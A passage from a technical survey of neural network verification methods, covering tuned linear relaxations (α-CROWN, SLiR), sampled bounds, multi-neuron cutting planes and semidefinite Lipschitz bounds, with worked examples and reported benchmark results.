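Gradient steps approach this slope automatically. At α = 1 the worst input is x = −1, where the bound equals 2α, so its derivative is 2. With a step size of 0.1, the first two steps move α to 0.8 and then 0.6, lowering the bound from 2 to 1.6 and then 1.2. This is enough to prove that y stays below 1.5, which the fixed slopes could not do. The third step overshoots to 0.4, where the worst input is x = 1 and the bound is again 1.2. With a constant step size, α would alternate between 0.6 and 0.4, so implementations gradually shrink the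 step size.

### Matching a linear program

In the tent network, the triangle's two lower edges give y ≤ 1 + x and y ≤ 1 − x. A lower line with slope α gives a weighted average of these two bounds, with weights 1 − α and α. At α = 1/2 the x terms cancel, leaving y ≤ 1.

A linear program finds the best bound that any such combination of constraints can give. Choosing the slopes is equivalent to choosing the weights, which are the program's dual variables. With the same pre-activation bounds, the best slopes therefore give exactly the linear program's optimum, as Xu and colleagues note based on earlier results by Salman and colleagues. Gradient steps may not reach this optimum because the search over slopes is not convex, but Xu and colleagues report that tuning the slopes can be 10 to 100 times faster than solving the linear program.

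### Tuning the pre-activation bounds as well

A linear program needs the pre-activation bounds l and u as fixed numbers, since treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. α-CROWN computes l and u through backward passes with their own slopes. Tuning those slopes tightens l and u, and the final bound can then be tighter than the one a linear program gives with the original values.

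The chain of two tent networks, w = v + 1 − 2 ReLU(v) with v = 2y − 1, shows how. Fixed slopes put v in [−1, 3] instead of [−1, 1], and w in [−2, 2]. A linear program that keeps [−1, 3] for the second neuron knows from the first neuron's two lower edges that v ≤ 1. The second neuron's chord then gives

w ≥ −(v + 1)/2 ≥ −1,

and its two lower edges give w ≤ 1. The program's range is therefore [−1, 1]. Tuning only the slopes of the final backward pass gives the same range.

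Now let s be the slope used at the first neuron when bounding v, and let t = |1 − 2s|. The upper limit on v becomes 1 + 2t. With slope 1/2 at the first neuron in the final pass, the lower bound on w is

−2t/(1 + t).

The lower bound is −1 for s = 1, about −0.67 for s = 3/4, and 0 for s = 1/2. The upper bound is still 1, so slopes of 1/2 at both neurons restore the exact range [0, 1]. The same slopes give [0, 1] for a chain of any length.

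Joint tuning can approach the single-neuron barrier without solving linear programs for every hidden neuron, but it doesn't produce bounds tighter than the barrier. In this example, the barrier is also [0, 1].

Xu and colleagues ran α-CROWN on a neural network for 200 tuning steps. At first, a linear program built from the untuned pre-activation bounds was much tighter than plain linear propagation, but the α-CROWN bound soon became tighter than that linear program. A new linear program built from the tuned pre-activation bounds was only slightly tighter than α-CROWN.

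### The procedure

LeCates and Wu set out the steps in Luna, their C++ implementation:

1. Run ordinary linear propagation. Save its slopes as starting values and its pre-activation bounds as reference values.
2. Give each unstable neuron a separate slope for each layer from which a backward pass reaches it. Keep one set of slopes for the lower output bounds and another for the upper ones.
3. Repeat the whole propagation with the current slopes. Add up the output bounds to get the objective, which is to make the sum of the lower bounds as high as possible or the sum of the upper bounds as low as possible.
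4. Compute the gradient of the objective with respect to every slope, including those behind the pre-activation bounds, and take a step. If this moves a slope below 0 or above 1, set it to the nearer end.
5. Reduce the step size and return to step 3, until a fixed number of steps is complete.

Xu and colleagues also stop early if the bound already proves the property or no longer improves.

The slopes are separate because the best slope depends on the quantity being bounded. The tent network needs slope 1/2 for its upper bound. If the same neuron also fed a second output, −ReLU(x), that output's upper bound would be −αx, which is exact only for α = 0. A shared slope would make at least one of the two bounds worse.

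The objective contains only the output bounds, so a step may loosen a pre-activation bound if that helps the output. The looser bound may then make more neurons unstable in later layers. Luna prevents this by using the tightest bound found so far for each pre-activation. It still computes the gradient as if it had used the latest bound, because otherwise the slopes behind a rejected bound would receive no gradient and could not improve. LeCates and Wu decided against adding the widths of the hidden intervals to the objective, because narrowing those intervals can conflict with tightening the output bounds, and the relative weights of the two goals would need adjusting for each network.

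### What tuning costs and gains

Each step repeats the full propagation and then differentiates it. Twenty steps for the lower bounds and twenty for the upper bounds require forty full runs, plus their gradients. The program also needs more memory than plain propagation, because it must keep the intermediate results of every backward pass until it has computed the gradients. The number of slopes grows with depth. A network with six layers of weights has five hidden layers, and the backward passes cross hidden layers 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 = 15 times, each time with a different set of slopes.

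*Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (Kern, Antal and colleagues, 2026) compares α-CROWN directly with plain propagation on two MNIST networks, each with six layers of 500 neurons. The tests used four processor cores and up to 100 images per network. Twenty tuning steps in each direction raised the number of certified images from 27 to 33 for the sigmoid network and from 10 to 20 for the tanh network. The total time rose from 16 to 3,185 seconds for the sigmoid network and from 19 to 3,579 seconds for the tanh network. Tuning thus took nearly 200 times as long as plain propagation, or about five times as long per step.

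Graphics processors make these times more manageable. LeCates and Wu also used twenty steps in tests on 11 sets of benchmark problems from the 2025 competition. On one A100 processor, Luna averaged 2 to 15 seconds per problem, depending on the set, and the widely used auto_LiRPA averaged 8 to 25 seconds. For image classifiers with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, Luna averaged 13 seconds and auto_LiRPA averaged 25.

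Both programs implement α-CROWN and used the same number of steps and the same initial step size, but their bounds sometimes differed. On one set, Luna's output intervals were about 10% narrower on average. For aircraft collision-avoidance networks, LeCates and Wu attribute the differences to small implementation details that lead the two searches to different local optima.

The gain can be much larger when a verifier has to bound many related problems. In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested α-CROWN inside a verifier that repeatedly splits a problem by whether chosen neurons are on or off. They used 100 gradient steps for the original problem and 10 for each subproblem. On the easiest set of CIFAR-10 problems, tuning the linear bounds cut the average time from 587 seconds to 12. On a deeper network, it cut the average from 2,999 seconds to 82. Splitting improved the plain bounds only slowly because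 they were so loose, so the extra work of tuning bounds for each subproblem saved time overall.

### Activations other than ReLU

ReLU's lower line is unusually simple to tune, because the same range of slopes works for every unstable neuron and the line always passes through the origin. Many recent networks use smooth activations such as GELU and Swish, for which both the upper and lower lines can vary. Changing a line's slope may make it cross the curve, so it also needs a new offset.

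Kern and colleagues calculate this offset directly. For an activation f on the interval [l, u] and any slope m, the line mx + b lies above f if

b = max (f(x) − mx) over l ≤ x ≤ u.

For an upper line with slope m, the smallest valid offset is the maximum of f(x) − mx over the interval. The minimum gives the offset for a line that bounds f from below. SLiR can therefore try any slope and shift the line until it is sound. For sigmoid and tanh, the maximum is at an end of the interval or at a point where the derivative of f equals m, and a formula gives these points.

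For activations with no such formula, SLiR replaces the curve with a chain of straight pieces before tuning starts. It fits the pieces to the curve, then moves each one up or down until it is a valid bound. To find how far to move a piece, it samples the curve and uses a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the curve can rise or fall between samples. This is the slow part, but it happens only once. During tuning, finding an offset requires checking only the ends of the pieces.

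Some slopes give sound lines that are never tighter than another sound line. For ReLU, a lower line with slope 1.2 must shift down to 1.2x − 0.2u, which is below the line x everywhere to the left of u. SLiR excludes such slopes by computing the smallest convex region around the curve and using only the slopes along its edge. For an unstable ReLU, this gives the usual range from 0 to 1 for the lower line and leaves only the chord as the upper line, which is why α-CROWN has no upper slope to tune.

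The next table gives the number of images, out of 100, certified for four-layer MNIST networks. The second column counts the correctly classified images for which PGD found no counterexample, so no method could certify more than that. "Before" and "after" refer to tuning.

| Activation | PGD limit | α-CROWN before | α-CROWN after | SLiR before | SLiR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GELU | 92 | 64 | 70 | 72 | 75 |
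| Swish | 86 | 34 | 47 | 76 | 76 |
| Mish | 92 | 0 | 6 | 63 | 66 |
| LiSHT | 95 | 0 | 9 | 81 | 86 |
| LogLog | 85 | Failed | Failed | 23 | 32 |
| AtanSq | 88 | 1 | 3 | 18 | 25 |

SLiR had most of its advantage before any tuning of the output bound. α-CROWN has a relaxation designed for GELU, and the two methods perform similarly on that activation. For Mish, x·tanh(ln(1 + eˣ)), α-CROWN relaxes each elementary function in the formula separately, so every activation adds several errors. SLiR encloses the whole curve between two lines, which it first adjusts to minimise the area between them.

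The paper's headline improvement of 7.8 times comes from the LiSHT network, where an earlier method that builds its lines from precomputed examples certified 11 images and SLiR certified 86. For Swish, the earlier method certified 74 images and SLiR certified 76.

SLiR's total times after tuning were between 4,800 and 7,000 seconds on four processor cores. These were 1.4 to 1.9 times α-CROWN's times, except for Mish, where α-CROWN took 16,172 seconds and SLiR took 6,213. On larger CIFAR-10 networks, tuning helped little. For GELU, it increased SLiR's time from 466 to 17,880 seconds and the number of certified images from 20 to 21. Kern and colleagues suggest that the neurons' intervals may be narrower in these networks, which leaves less choice of slope.

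The restriction on slopes mattered more than the details of the Lipschitz calculation. When Kern and colleagues allowed every slope the curve has on the interval, the number of certified images after tuning fell from 86 to 79 for LiSHT and from 32 to 25 for LogLog.

### Sampling the pre-activation bounds

Even the best-tuned pre-activation bounds can be wider than the true ranges. *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification* (Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli, 2025) estimates the ranges by sampling instead. Its method, PT-LiRPA, runs the network on random inputs from the box, records each neuron's lowest and highest values, and uses these as l and u in ordinary linear propagation. Sampling adds very little computation.

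The sampled interval usually misses the extremes, so the resulting bound is no longer guaranteed to hold. In the chain of two tents, suppose the samples of v reach only from −0.998 to 0.998. The second neuron's chord is then (v + 0.998)/2, and the lower bound on w is 0.002. This bound is wrong by 0.002, since w can be 0, but it is far closer to the true minimum than the −2 from fixed slopes.

The guarantee is now probabilistic. Its first part uses a result of Wilks on tolerance limits, by which, with a chosen confidence, at most a chosen fraction of further random inputs will give values outside the sampled interval. For the lower end of the interval, the chance that n samples all miss the lowest 0.1% of values is 0.999ⁿ, which drops below 1% at about 4,600 samples. This limits how often values fall outside the interval but not how far, so Marzari and colleagues add two results from extreme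 value theory that bound the distance between the sampled minimum and the true one.

Marzari and colleagues report certified radii, at a confidence of at least 99%, up to 3.31 times as large as those from PROVEN and up to 2.26 times as large as those from randomised smoothing, two earlier probabilistic methods. The radii were up to 3.62 times as large as those from worst-case methods, including α-CROWN. Marzari and colleagues don't regard the worst-case methods as direct competitors, because those methods prove a stronger statement. A larger radius may come partly from removing looseness in the bounds and partly from ignoring rare but real inputs.

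The second effect can be large when there are many inputs. For example, if a first-layer neuron reads 784 pixels with weights of equal size w, its pre-activation can move by 784wε from the centre, but the standard deviation for random inputs is about 16wε. The largest movement among 4,600 samples is typically about 60wε, or 8% of the true limit. The sampled interval satisfies the tolerance guarantee but leaves out most of the range an attacker could use. Exceptions at different neurons can also add up. If each of 1,000 neurons leaves its sampled interval on a different 0.1% of inputs, every input pushes some neuron outside its interval.

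Marzari and colleagues argue that worst-case verification is often too strict, since a single bad input makes a whole region count as unsafe, however unlikely that input is. The argument is reasonable when disturbances are random, the samples follow the same distribution, and an occasional failure is tolerable. Sensor noise could be such a case. The argument does not hold against an attacker, who would search for the inputs that sampling misses. Marzari and colleagues also recommend the method for problems that formal verifiers leave undecided, where a statement with 99% confidence is more informative than "unknown".

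### What tuning cannot remove

Tuned slopes still relax each neuron separately. For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1], the upper bound is

(x + 1)/2 − αx.

The upper bound's maximum is 1 when the slope is 0 or 1, and 1/2 when the slope is 1/2. The true output is always 0, so tuning the slope removes half of the error. The other half is due to the single-neuron barrier. For max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y), the upper bound of 3/2 on the unit square uses only the chord, so tuning the slope doesn't improve it.

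On trained networks, the barrier can account for most of the error, as it did for the MNIST network that Salman and colleagues trained against PGD attacks and tested at ε = 0.1. On the CIFAR-10 network with GELU, tuned SLiR certified 21 images, while PGD found no counterexample for 60. The gap of 39 is an upper limit on what the relaxation loses, because some of those images may be vulnerable to attacks that PGD missed.

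Tuning also helps little when bounding derivatives. Shi and colleagues' relaxation of a Jacobian product has no free slopes, so better lines can help only by tightening the pre-activation bounds.

The same limit applies to functions of several variables. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) encloses the equations of motion of a controlled system between two flat surfaces with adjustable slopes, and shifts each surface until it is a valid bound. The paper shows that one flat surface can be exact only if the piecewise linear bound it replaces is already flat. Otherwise, the method divides the region and fits new surfaces to each part. A verifier can instead split on the state of a neuron. Plain bound propagation cannot fully use the resulting constraint, so *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues) includes it through additional tunable multipliers.

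## Linear constraints on several neurons at once

Adding linear inequalities can rule out some of the impossible combinations of neuron values that cause the single-neuron barrier. Such an inequality is called a cutting plane, or cut, and it is valid if the neuron values produced by every real input satisfy it.

Suppose two neurons have pre-activations z₁ = (a + b)/2 and z₂ = (a − b)/2 and outputs r₁ and r₂, where the inputs a and b each range from −1 to 1. Both pre-activations also range from −1 to 1, so the triangles give r₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 and r₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. Adding these gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1 + a/2, which reaches 3/2 when a = 1. But r₁ + r₂ is at most |z₁| + |z₂|, which equals the larger of |a| and |b| and so never exceeds 1. Adding the cut r₁ + r₂ ≤ 1 lowers the upper bound from 3/2 to the true maximum.

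Finding every useful cut for a whole layer takes far too long. As Müller, Makarchuk and colleagues (2021) explain in *PRIMA*, the number of corners in the region of possible pre-activations can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. Converting those corners into inequalities takes exponential time again. Practical methods compute cuts for small parts of the network, or only the cuts that a particular bound needs.

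### Small groups of neurons

k-ReLU, introduced by Singh and colleagues in 2019, relaxes groups of k neurons from the same layer jointly. For each group it computes the smallest convex region that contains the possible pre-activations and outputs, using a simplified description of the pre-activations. This region has 2k dimensions, and k-ReLU computes it exactly, which limits the method to small groups and not many of them.

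PRIMA uses the same idea with a faster calculation. It divides each layer into sets of neurons and selects groups within each set, usually three to five neurons per group, while limiting how much any two groups overlap. Using every group is impractical, since a layer of 100 neurons contains 161,700 groups of three. For each group of k neurons, PRIMA bounds every weighted sum of their pre-activations with coefficients −1, 0 or 1, which gives 3ᵏ − 1 inequalities, or 26 for three neurons. For the pair above, these inequalities describe the possible pre-activations exactly.

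PRIMA next splits this region according to which pre-activations are positive. Every ReLU in the group is linear on each piece, so PRIMA can bound the pieces tightly and then enclose them all in one convex region. It computes that region approximately, in polynomial time, so it can process up to 100 times as many groups as k-ReLU. It then adds the resulting inequalities to a linear program for the whole network.

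In tests from 2021, PRIMA verified up to 14% more images than earlier methods on ReLU networks, up to 30% more on sigmoid networks and up to 34% more on tanh networks. It also verified a self-driving network of more than 100,000 neurons within a few minutes.

### One neuron together with its inputs

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) relates a neuron to the neurons that feed it, instead of to others in its own layer. The triangle relaxation describes r = ReLU(z) using only the pre-activation z. The new relaxation writes z as the weighted sum w·x + b and takes the smallest convex region containing every pair (x, r) for which each input xᵢ is within its own range. It still treats one ReLU at a time, but the single-neuron barrier doesn't apply because its inequalities use the neuron's individual inputs, not just z.

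For max(x, y) = y + ReLU(x − y) on the unit square, the new relaxation replaces the triangle's upper edge with two inequalities:

r ≤ x and r ≤ 1 − y.

The triangle's inequality, r ≤ (x − y + 1)/2, is the average of these two. The second lowers the upper bound on the maximum from 3/2 to the exact value, 1.

In general, let pᵢ be the end of input i's range that lowers the pre-activation, and qᵢ the end that raises it. For a set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the pre-activation when the inputs in I are at their lowering ends and the others are at their raising ends. There is one inequality for each set I and further input h such that ℓ(I) ≥ 0 but moving h as well makes the pre-activation negative:

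r ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − pᵢ) + ℓ(I)(x_h − p_h)/(q_h − p_h),

where the sum covers the inputs in I. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues prove that these inequalities, together with r ≥ 0, r ≥ w·x + b and the input ranges, describe the region exactly.

The number of inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs because many sets I can qualify. For d inputs with non-zero weights, the maximum is ⌈d/2⌉ times the number of ways to choose ⌈d/2⌉ inputs from d. This is 1,260 for 10 inputs, about 1.8 million for 20 and about 5 × 10³⁰ for 100.

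The improvement over the triangle can also grow with the number of inputs. Suppose a neuron adds 100 inputs, each between −1 and 1, and half are 1 and half are −1. The pre-activation is 0, and the triangle allows an output of up to 50. The new relaxation allows only the correct value, 0, because this combination of inputs is a corner of the box and so isn't an average of other permitted combinations.

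### Finding the inequality that matters

A solver doesn't need the full list. It can start with the triangle, find the point where the relaxed output is highest, and add the inequality that this point violates most. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues show how to find that inequality quickly:

1. Start with every input at its raising end.
2. Move the inputs to their lowering ends one at a time, beginning with those whose current values are closest to that end as a fraction of their range.
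3. Stop when the next move would make the pre-activation negative. The inputs already moved form I, and the next one is h.

Sorting the n inputs takes time proportional to n log n, and a refinement reduces this to n. For the maximum of two numbers, the triangle's worst point is x = y = 1 with r = 1/2. At that point, y is already at the end of its range that lowers the pre-activation, because its weight is negative. Moving y first brings the pre-activation to 0, and moving x next would make it negative. The result is r ≤ 1 − y, the inequality that corrects the bound.

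Two algorithms use this search. One of them, OptC2V, solves the linear program for the triangle relaxation, adds the most violated inequality for each earlier neuron and solves the program again. In the experiments, it did this three times for every bound, including the pre-activation bounds.

FastC2V uses linear bound propagation. It first makes a backward pass with DeepPoly's lines, which finds the worst input but not the relaxed values of the hidden neurons. A forward pass through the same lines computes those values. The algorithm then runs the search at each neuron and, if it finds a violated inequality, replaces that neuron's upper line. Finally, it makes another backward pass with the new lines and keeps the better of the two bounds.

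Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested both algorithms on the first 1,000 test images for each of seven networks, excluding images the network misclassified. The table shows the number of images verified for five of the networks, with the average seconds per image in brackets. "6 × 100" means six layers of 100 neurons. The last row counts the images for which a gradient-based attack found no counterexample.

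| Method | Constraints used | 6 × 100, MNIST | 9 × 200, MNIST | Small convolutional, MNIST | Large convolutional, MNIST | Small convolutional, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | One upper and one lower line per neuron | 160 (0.7) | 259 (5.6) | 162 (0.9) | 652 (7.4) | 359 (2.8) |
| FastC2V | As DeepPoly, with upper lines from the new family | 279 (8.7) | 392 (57) | 274 (5.3) | 691 (16) | 390 (15) |
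| Triangle linear program | One upper and two lower lines per neuron | 201 (51) | 307 (2,825) | 242 (23) | 743 (25) | 373 (38) |
| OptC2V | Triangle plus up to three new inequalities per neuron | 429 (137) | 528 (3,451) | 436 (55) | 771 (102) | 398 (105) |
| kPoly (uses k-ReLU) | Joint inequalities on groups of neurons | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| Attack limit | – | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

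kPoly's developers reported its counts, along with average times between 40 seconds and 8 minutes. Those times may not be comparable with the others.

FastC2V verified more images than the triangle linear program on six of the seven networks and took 2% to 40% as long, so a fast method had passed the single-neuron barrier. The exception was the large convolutional network. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms*, give a likely reason: FastC2V uses only two constraints per neuron at once, so its bound can be looser than the triangle's.

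OptC2V verified more images than the triangle program on every network and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long. It also verified more than kPoly on five of the seven networks. On the 9 × 200 network, it still left undecided 383 images for which the attack had found no counterexample.

OptC2V and kPoly remove different errors. kPoly groups neurons, which makes the bounds for ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) exact. The relaxation OptC2V uses doesn't improve those bounds, because each neuron has only one input and the relaxation is then the same as the triangle. It does make the bound for the maximum of two numbers exact, while grouping unstable neurons doesn't. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches.

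### Active Set and Saddle Point

OptC2V needed almost an hour per image on the 9 × 200 network, mostly to solve linear programs. De Palma and colleagues replace the general-purpose solver with two algorithms that run on graphics processors. Both work on the dual problem, so they can improve the multipliers step by step and stop at any time with a valid bound. But there are exponentially many multipliers, because each of the exponentially many inequalities has its own.

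Active Set keeps a short list of inequalities and sets the multipliers of all others to zero. In the main bounding tests, it first ran 500 steps with only the triangle's constraints. It then ran the linear-time search at regular intervals, adding two new inequalities per neuron each time, up to a total of seven. Memory and time per step grow with the list, so available memory limits how tight the bound can become.

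Saddle Point avoids storing the list. The bound depends on the multipliers only through a few sums for each neuron, so the algorithm stores only those sums. At each step, it finds the most violated inequality for each neuron and calculates what the sums would be if only that inequality had a non-zero multiplier. It then moves the stored sums a small distance towards those values. Memory therefore grows only in proportion to the number of neurons, however many inequalities the algorithm uses. But the method has to limit the total size of each neuron's multipliers. De Palma and colleagues set this limit by a heuristic, and if it is too low, the algorithm can't reach the relaxation's best bound.

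Both algorithms also keep the neuron's pre-activation bounds l and u as separate constraints. The new inequalities use only the range of each input, while backward substitution often gives a narrower range for the weighted sum. De Palma and colleagues give an example in which leaving out l and u makes the new relaxation looser than the triangle.

The running-time comparison used a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training and 2,567 images, at ε = 5/255. Gurobi, a commercial solver, solved the triangle program with one extra inequality per neuron. After 600 steps, Active Set's bounds were tighter on average than Gurobi's and took about one-twentieth of the time to compute. With 1,050 or 1,650 steps, they were much tighter still and took only a fraction of Gurobi's time. Part of the speed comes from the graphics processor, but Active Set also gave better bounds in less time on four ordinary processor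 cores.

After 80 steps, Saddle Point's bounds were rarely better than those from the triangle alone, whereas Active Set's were markedly better. The difference shrank in longer runs. Starting Saddle Point from multipliers that Active Set had already improved gave tighter average bounds than running Active Set alone for the same total time.

De Palma and colleagues then used the bounds in a verifier that splits hard problems into subproblems. They tested 100 CIFAR-10 problems on a network of 3,172 ReLUs, with a limit of one hour each. Replacing triangle bounds with 100 steps of Active Set reduced the average number of subproblems from about 68,600 to 9,500 and the average time from 827 to 422 seconds. Time-outs fell from 19% to 7%. Gurobi, with one extra inequality per neuron, needed only about 1,600 subproblems but averaged 949 seconds because each bound took longer to compute.

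Tighter bounds did not always save time, even with the faster solver. On a wider network, a version that used Active Set only for the harder subproblems averaged 163 seconds with 100 steps, 181 with 600 and 286 with 1,650. Taking more steps reduced the number of subproblems, but not by enough to offset the extra work on each one.

### Cuts across layers

The methods so far link neurons within one layer or in adjacent layers. Mao and colleagues proved that even the tightest layer-by-layer relaxation can leave a large error. *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) presents GCP-CROWN, which accepts linear inequalities, called cuts, on neurons from any layers. A cut may contain pre-activations, outputs and on/off variables, which are 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off. For example, if s₁ and s₂ are the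 on/off variables of two neurons, the cut s₁ + s₂ ≤ 1 means that the neurons are never on together. The relaxation allows each variable to take any value from 0 to 1, but the cut still restricts their sum.

GCP-CROWN includes these cuts in bound propagation without a linear-program solver. Suppose a cut has the form c ≤ d, where c is a combination of the network's variables. For any multiplier β ≥ 0, the quantity β(d − c) is never negative at an actual input, so an upper bound on the output plus this quantity is also an upper bound on the output alone. Backward substitution includes the extra terms, and gradient steps adjust β together with the lower slopes.

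For the output r₁ − r₂, where both neurons compute ReLU(x), the cut r₁ − r₂ ≤ 0 changes the expression to

(1 − β)(r₁ − r₂).

At β = 1 this is 0, so the neurons cancel before the relaxation introduces any error. A cut with on/off variables can also change the slope of a neuron's upper line, which is always the chord in α-CROWN.

GCP-CROWN gets its cuts from a mixed-integer programming solver. Zhang and colleagues had noticed that such solvers, sometimes without splitting, could quickly solve some problems on which leading neural-network verifiers timed out. They attributed this to the solvers' cuts. GCP-CROWN therefore turns off the solver's splitting and uses only its cuts. The solver runs on the CPU while bound propagation and splitting run on the GPU.

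In 2022, GCP-CROWN became the first verifier to solve every problem in the oval20 benchmark, in less than 5 seconds on average. On the harder oval21 benchmark, it verified twice as many problems as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. GCP-CROWN also used splitting to get these results, so they don't measure the gain from the cuts alone.

A successor by Zhou and colleagues (2024) infers cuts from splits the verifier has already made. For example, if splitting has ruled out every input for which neuron 1 is on and neuron 2 is off, then s₁ ≤ s₂ is a valid cut everywhere else. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, point out that these cuts can't tighten the first bound, which is computed before any splitting. They also argue that running a mixed-integer solver, or computing joint constraints for every neuron, may take too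 long on larger networks.

### Choosing a few neurons

Shmuel and Katz's method, PMNR, computes joint constraints for only two or three neurons at a time. It chooses them with a score adapted from a rule for deciding which neuron to split. To score an undecided neuron, it considers the neuron's possible states, such as on and off, and estimates how wide the output's range remains. It then takes the two or three highest-scoring neurons from the layer with the highest total score.

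For d chosen neurons, PMNR forms sums and differences of their relaxation errors, with coefficients of −1, 0 or 1, at least two of them non-zero. This gives 3ᵈ − 2d − 1 combinations, which is 4 for two neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. To bound a combination, the method computes a limit for each set of on/off states and keeps the loosest one, so the constraint is valid even if some of those sets can't occur. Linear programs then use the new constraints to tighten the bounds throughout the network, and the process repeats up to ten times.

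Shmuel and Katz added PMNR to Marabou, an established verifier, using it in place of DeepPoly only to compute the initial bounds. They tested 344 robustness problems on six MNIST networks, with a limit of 14,100 seconds per problem. Marabou solved 301 problems with PMNR and 202 with DeepPoly. With PMNR-ALL, which computes joint constraints for nearly all undecided neurons, Marabou solved only 94.

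Much of the gain came from one network with eight layers of 100 leaky ReLUs. PMNR solved 98 of 100 problems on that network, compared with 33 for DeepPoly and none for PMNR-ALL. On a similar network with five layers, DeepPoly already solved 97 and PMNR solved all 100. On a network that combined ReLU, sign and maximum functions, PMNR and DeepPoly each solved 18 of 36 problems.

PMNR averaged 619 seconds per solved problem and DeepPoly averaged 751, but each average covers a different set of problems. DeepPoly was faster on many easy problems because PMNR's extra constraints weren't needed. Shmuel and Katz used their own PMNR-ALL as a stand-in for full multi-neuron methods. They didn't test PRIMA or k-ReLU, so the results don't show how PMNR compares with either.

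Treating only a few neurons jointly can also leave problems unsolved. On a network with ReLU, multiplication and softmax operations, PMNR solved 29 of 36 problems in an average of 54 seconds, while PMNR-ALL solved all 36 but took 6,485 seconds on average.

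## Semidefinite bounds and cheaper versions of them

Quadratic constraints can link all the neurons in a layer at once, whereas linear constraints usually link only a few. Quadratic constraints work best when the limit on the perturbation is also quadratic, such as a limit on its Euclidean length, or l2 norm. LipSDP and the ECLipsE algorithms bound l2 Lipschitz constants, and SDP-CROWN bounds margins over l2 balls.

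Their results can't be ranked against the l-infinity results reported so far, because the same limit allows very different perturbations in the two norms.

### What squares add

Suppose the pre-activations (z₁, z₂) of two ReLU neurons can lie anywhere in a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Linear bound propagation uses only the range of each pre-activation, −1 to 1, and bounds the outputs r₁ and r₂ by the chords r₁ ≤ (z₁ + 1)/2 and r₂ ≤ (z₂ + 1)/2. These bounds add up to 1 + (z₁ + z₂)/2, which reaches about 1.71 on the disc. The true maximum of r₁ + r₂ is √2, or about 1.41.

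Every ReLU output also satisfies r² = rz, because r is either 0 or z. Adding this equation for the two neurons gives

r₁² + r₂² = r₁z₁ + r₂z₂.

The right-hand side is at most the length of (r₁, r₂) times the length of (z₁, z₂). The length of (r₁, r₂) is therefore at most 1, which gives r₁ + r₂ ≤ √2, the exact answer. The squares add up to a squared length, which the disc limits.

A semidefinite program (SDP) can use constraints of this kind. It resembles a linear program but can also require a symmetric matrix M, whose entries depend linearly on the unknowns, to be positive semidefinite. This means that the quadratic expression vᵀMv is at least 0 for every vector v. The single-neuron barrier doesn't apply to SDPs, and because they are convex, solvers can find their global optimum.

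### LipSDP

*Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues, 2019) bounds the l2 Lipschitz constant over the whole input space. Its method, LipSDP, uses only the fact that the activation function is slope-restricted, meaning that a line through any two points of its graph has a slope within fixed limits (0 and 1 for ReLU and tanh).

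Compare the values in a network with one hidden layer at two different inputs. If a neuron's pre-activation differs by Δz and its output by Δr, slope restriction is equivalent to

Δr(Δz − Δr) ≥ 0.

LipSDP gives each neuron a multiplier λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest L such that

L²‖Δx‖² − ‖Δy‖² − 2 Σ λᵢΔrᵢ(Δzᵢ − Δrᵢ) ≥ 0

for all vectors Δx and Δr, including combinations that the network can't produce. For two real inputs the sum is never negative, so ‖Δy‖ ≤ L‖Δx‖.

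Substituting Δz = W₁Δx and Δy = W₂Δr makes the left-hand side a quadratic expression in Δx and Δr. The condition then says that a matrix with the block rows

(L²I, −W₁ᵀΛ) and (−ΛW₁, 2Λ − W₂ᵀW₂)

is positive semidefinite, where Λ is the diagonal matrix of multipliers. Its entries are linear in L² and the λᵢ, so minimising L² is a semidefinite program. Deeper networks add further blocks for each layer. The biases and the input region don't appear, which is why the bound is global.

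The gain over multiplying the layers' norms is easy to see in

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(10x₁) + 10 ReLU(x₂).

The network's true Lipschitz constant is 10√2, or about 14.1. The first layer's norm is 10 and the second's is about 10.05, so their product gives a bound of 100.5. That bound could be tight only if the second layer amplified most what the first had already stretched most, but here the two layers amplify different neurons. LipSDP gives the true constant when each neuron has its own multiplier, and about 55.5 when the whole layer shares one.

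Fazlyab and colleagues call these versions LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. They also propose LipSDP-Network, which adds a constraint for every pair of neurons and which they present as the most accurate. But its pair constraint isn't valid in general. It applies slope restriction to the difference between two neurons, although they may be at different points on the activation curve. Take

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x + 1).

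The two pre-activations always change by the same amount, so the pair constraint forces the two outputs to change by the same amount too. LipSDP-Network can then return a Lipschitz constant arbitrarily close to 0, which is wrong because f falls from 0 to −1 between x = −1 and x = 0. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) cites a published counterexample and builds only on the other two versions of LipSDP.

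Slope restriction can also make the bound loose. The function ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) = x has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but LipSDP-Neuron gives 2, the same as treating the two derivative factors as independent. LipSDP can never give less than the norm of the product of all the weight matrices, because a network with identity activations also satisfies the slope limits. Fazlyab and colleagues use this norm as a lower bound on the true constant, and report that their bounds for MNIST networks with five hidden layers almost coincide with the true values. But for ReLU networks the norm isn't always a lower bound, since it is 2 in the example above. The MNIST comparison therefore shows that LipSDP came close to the smallest bound slope restriction allows, which may still be above the true constant.

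### Why size is a problem

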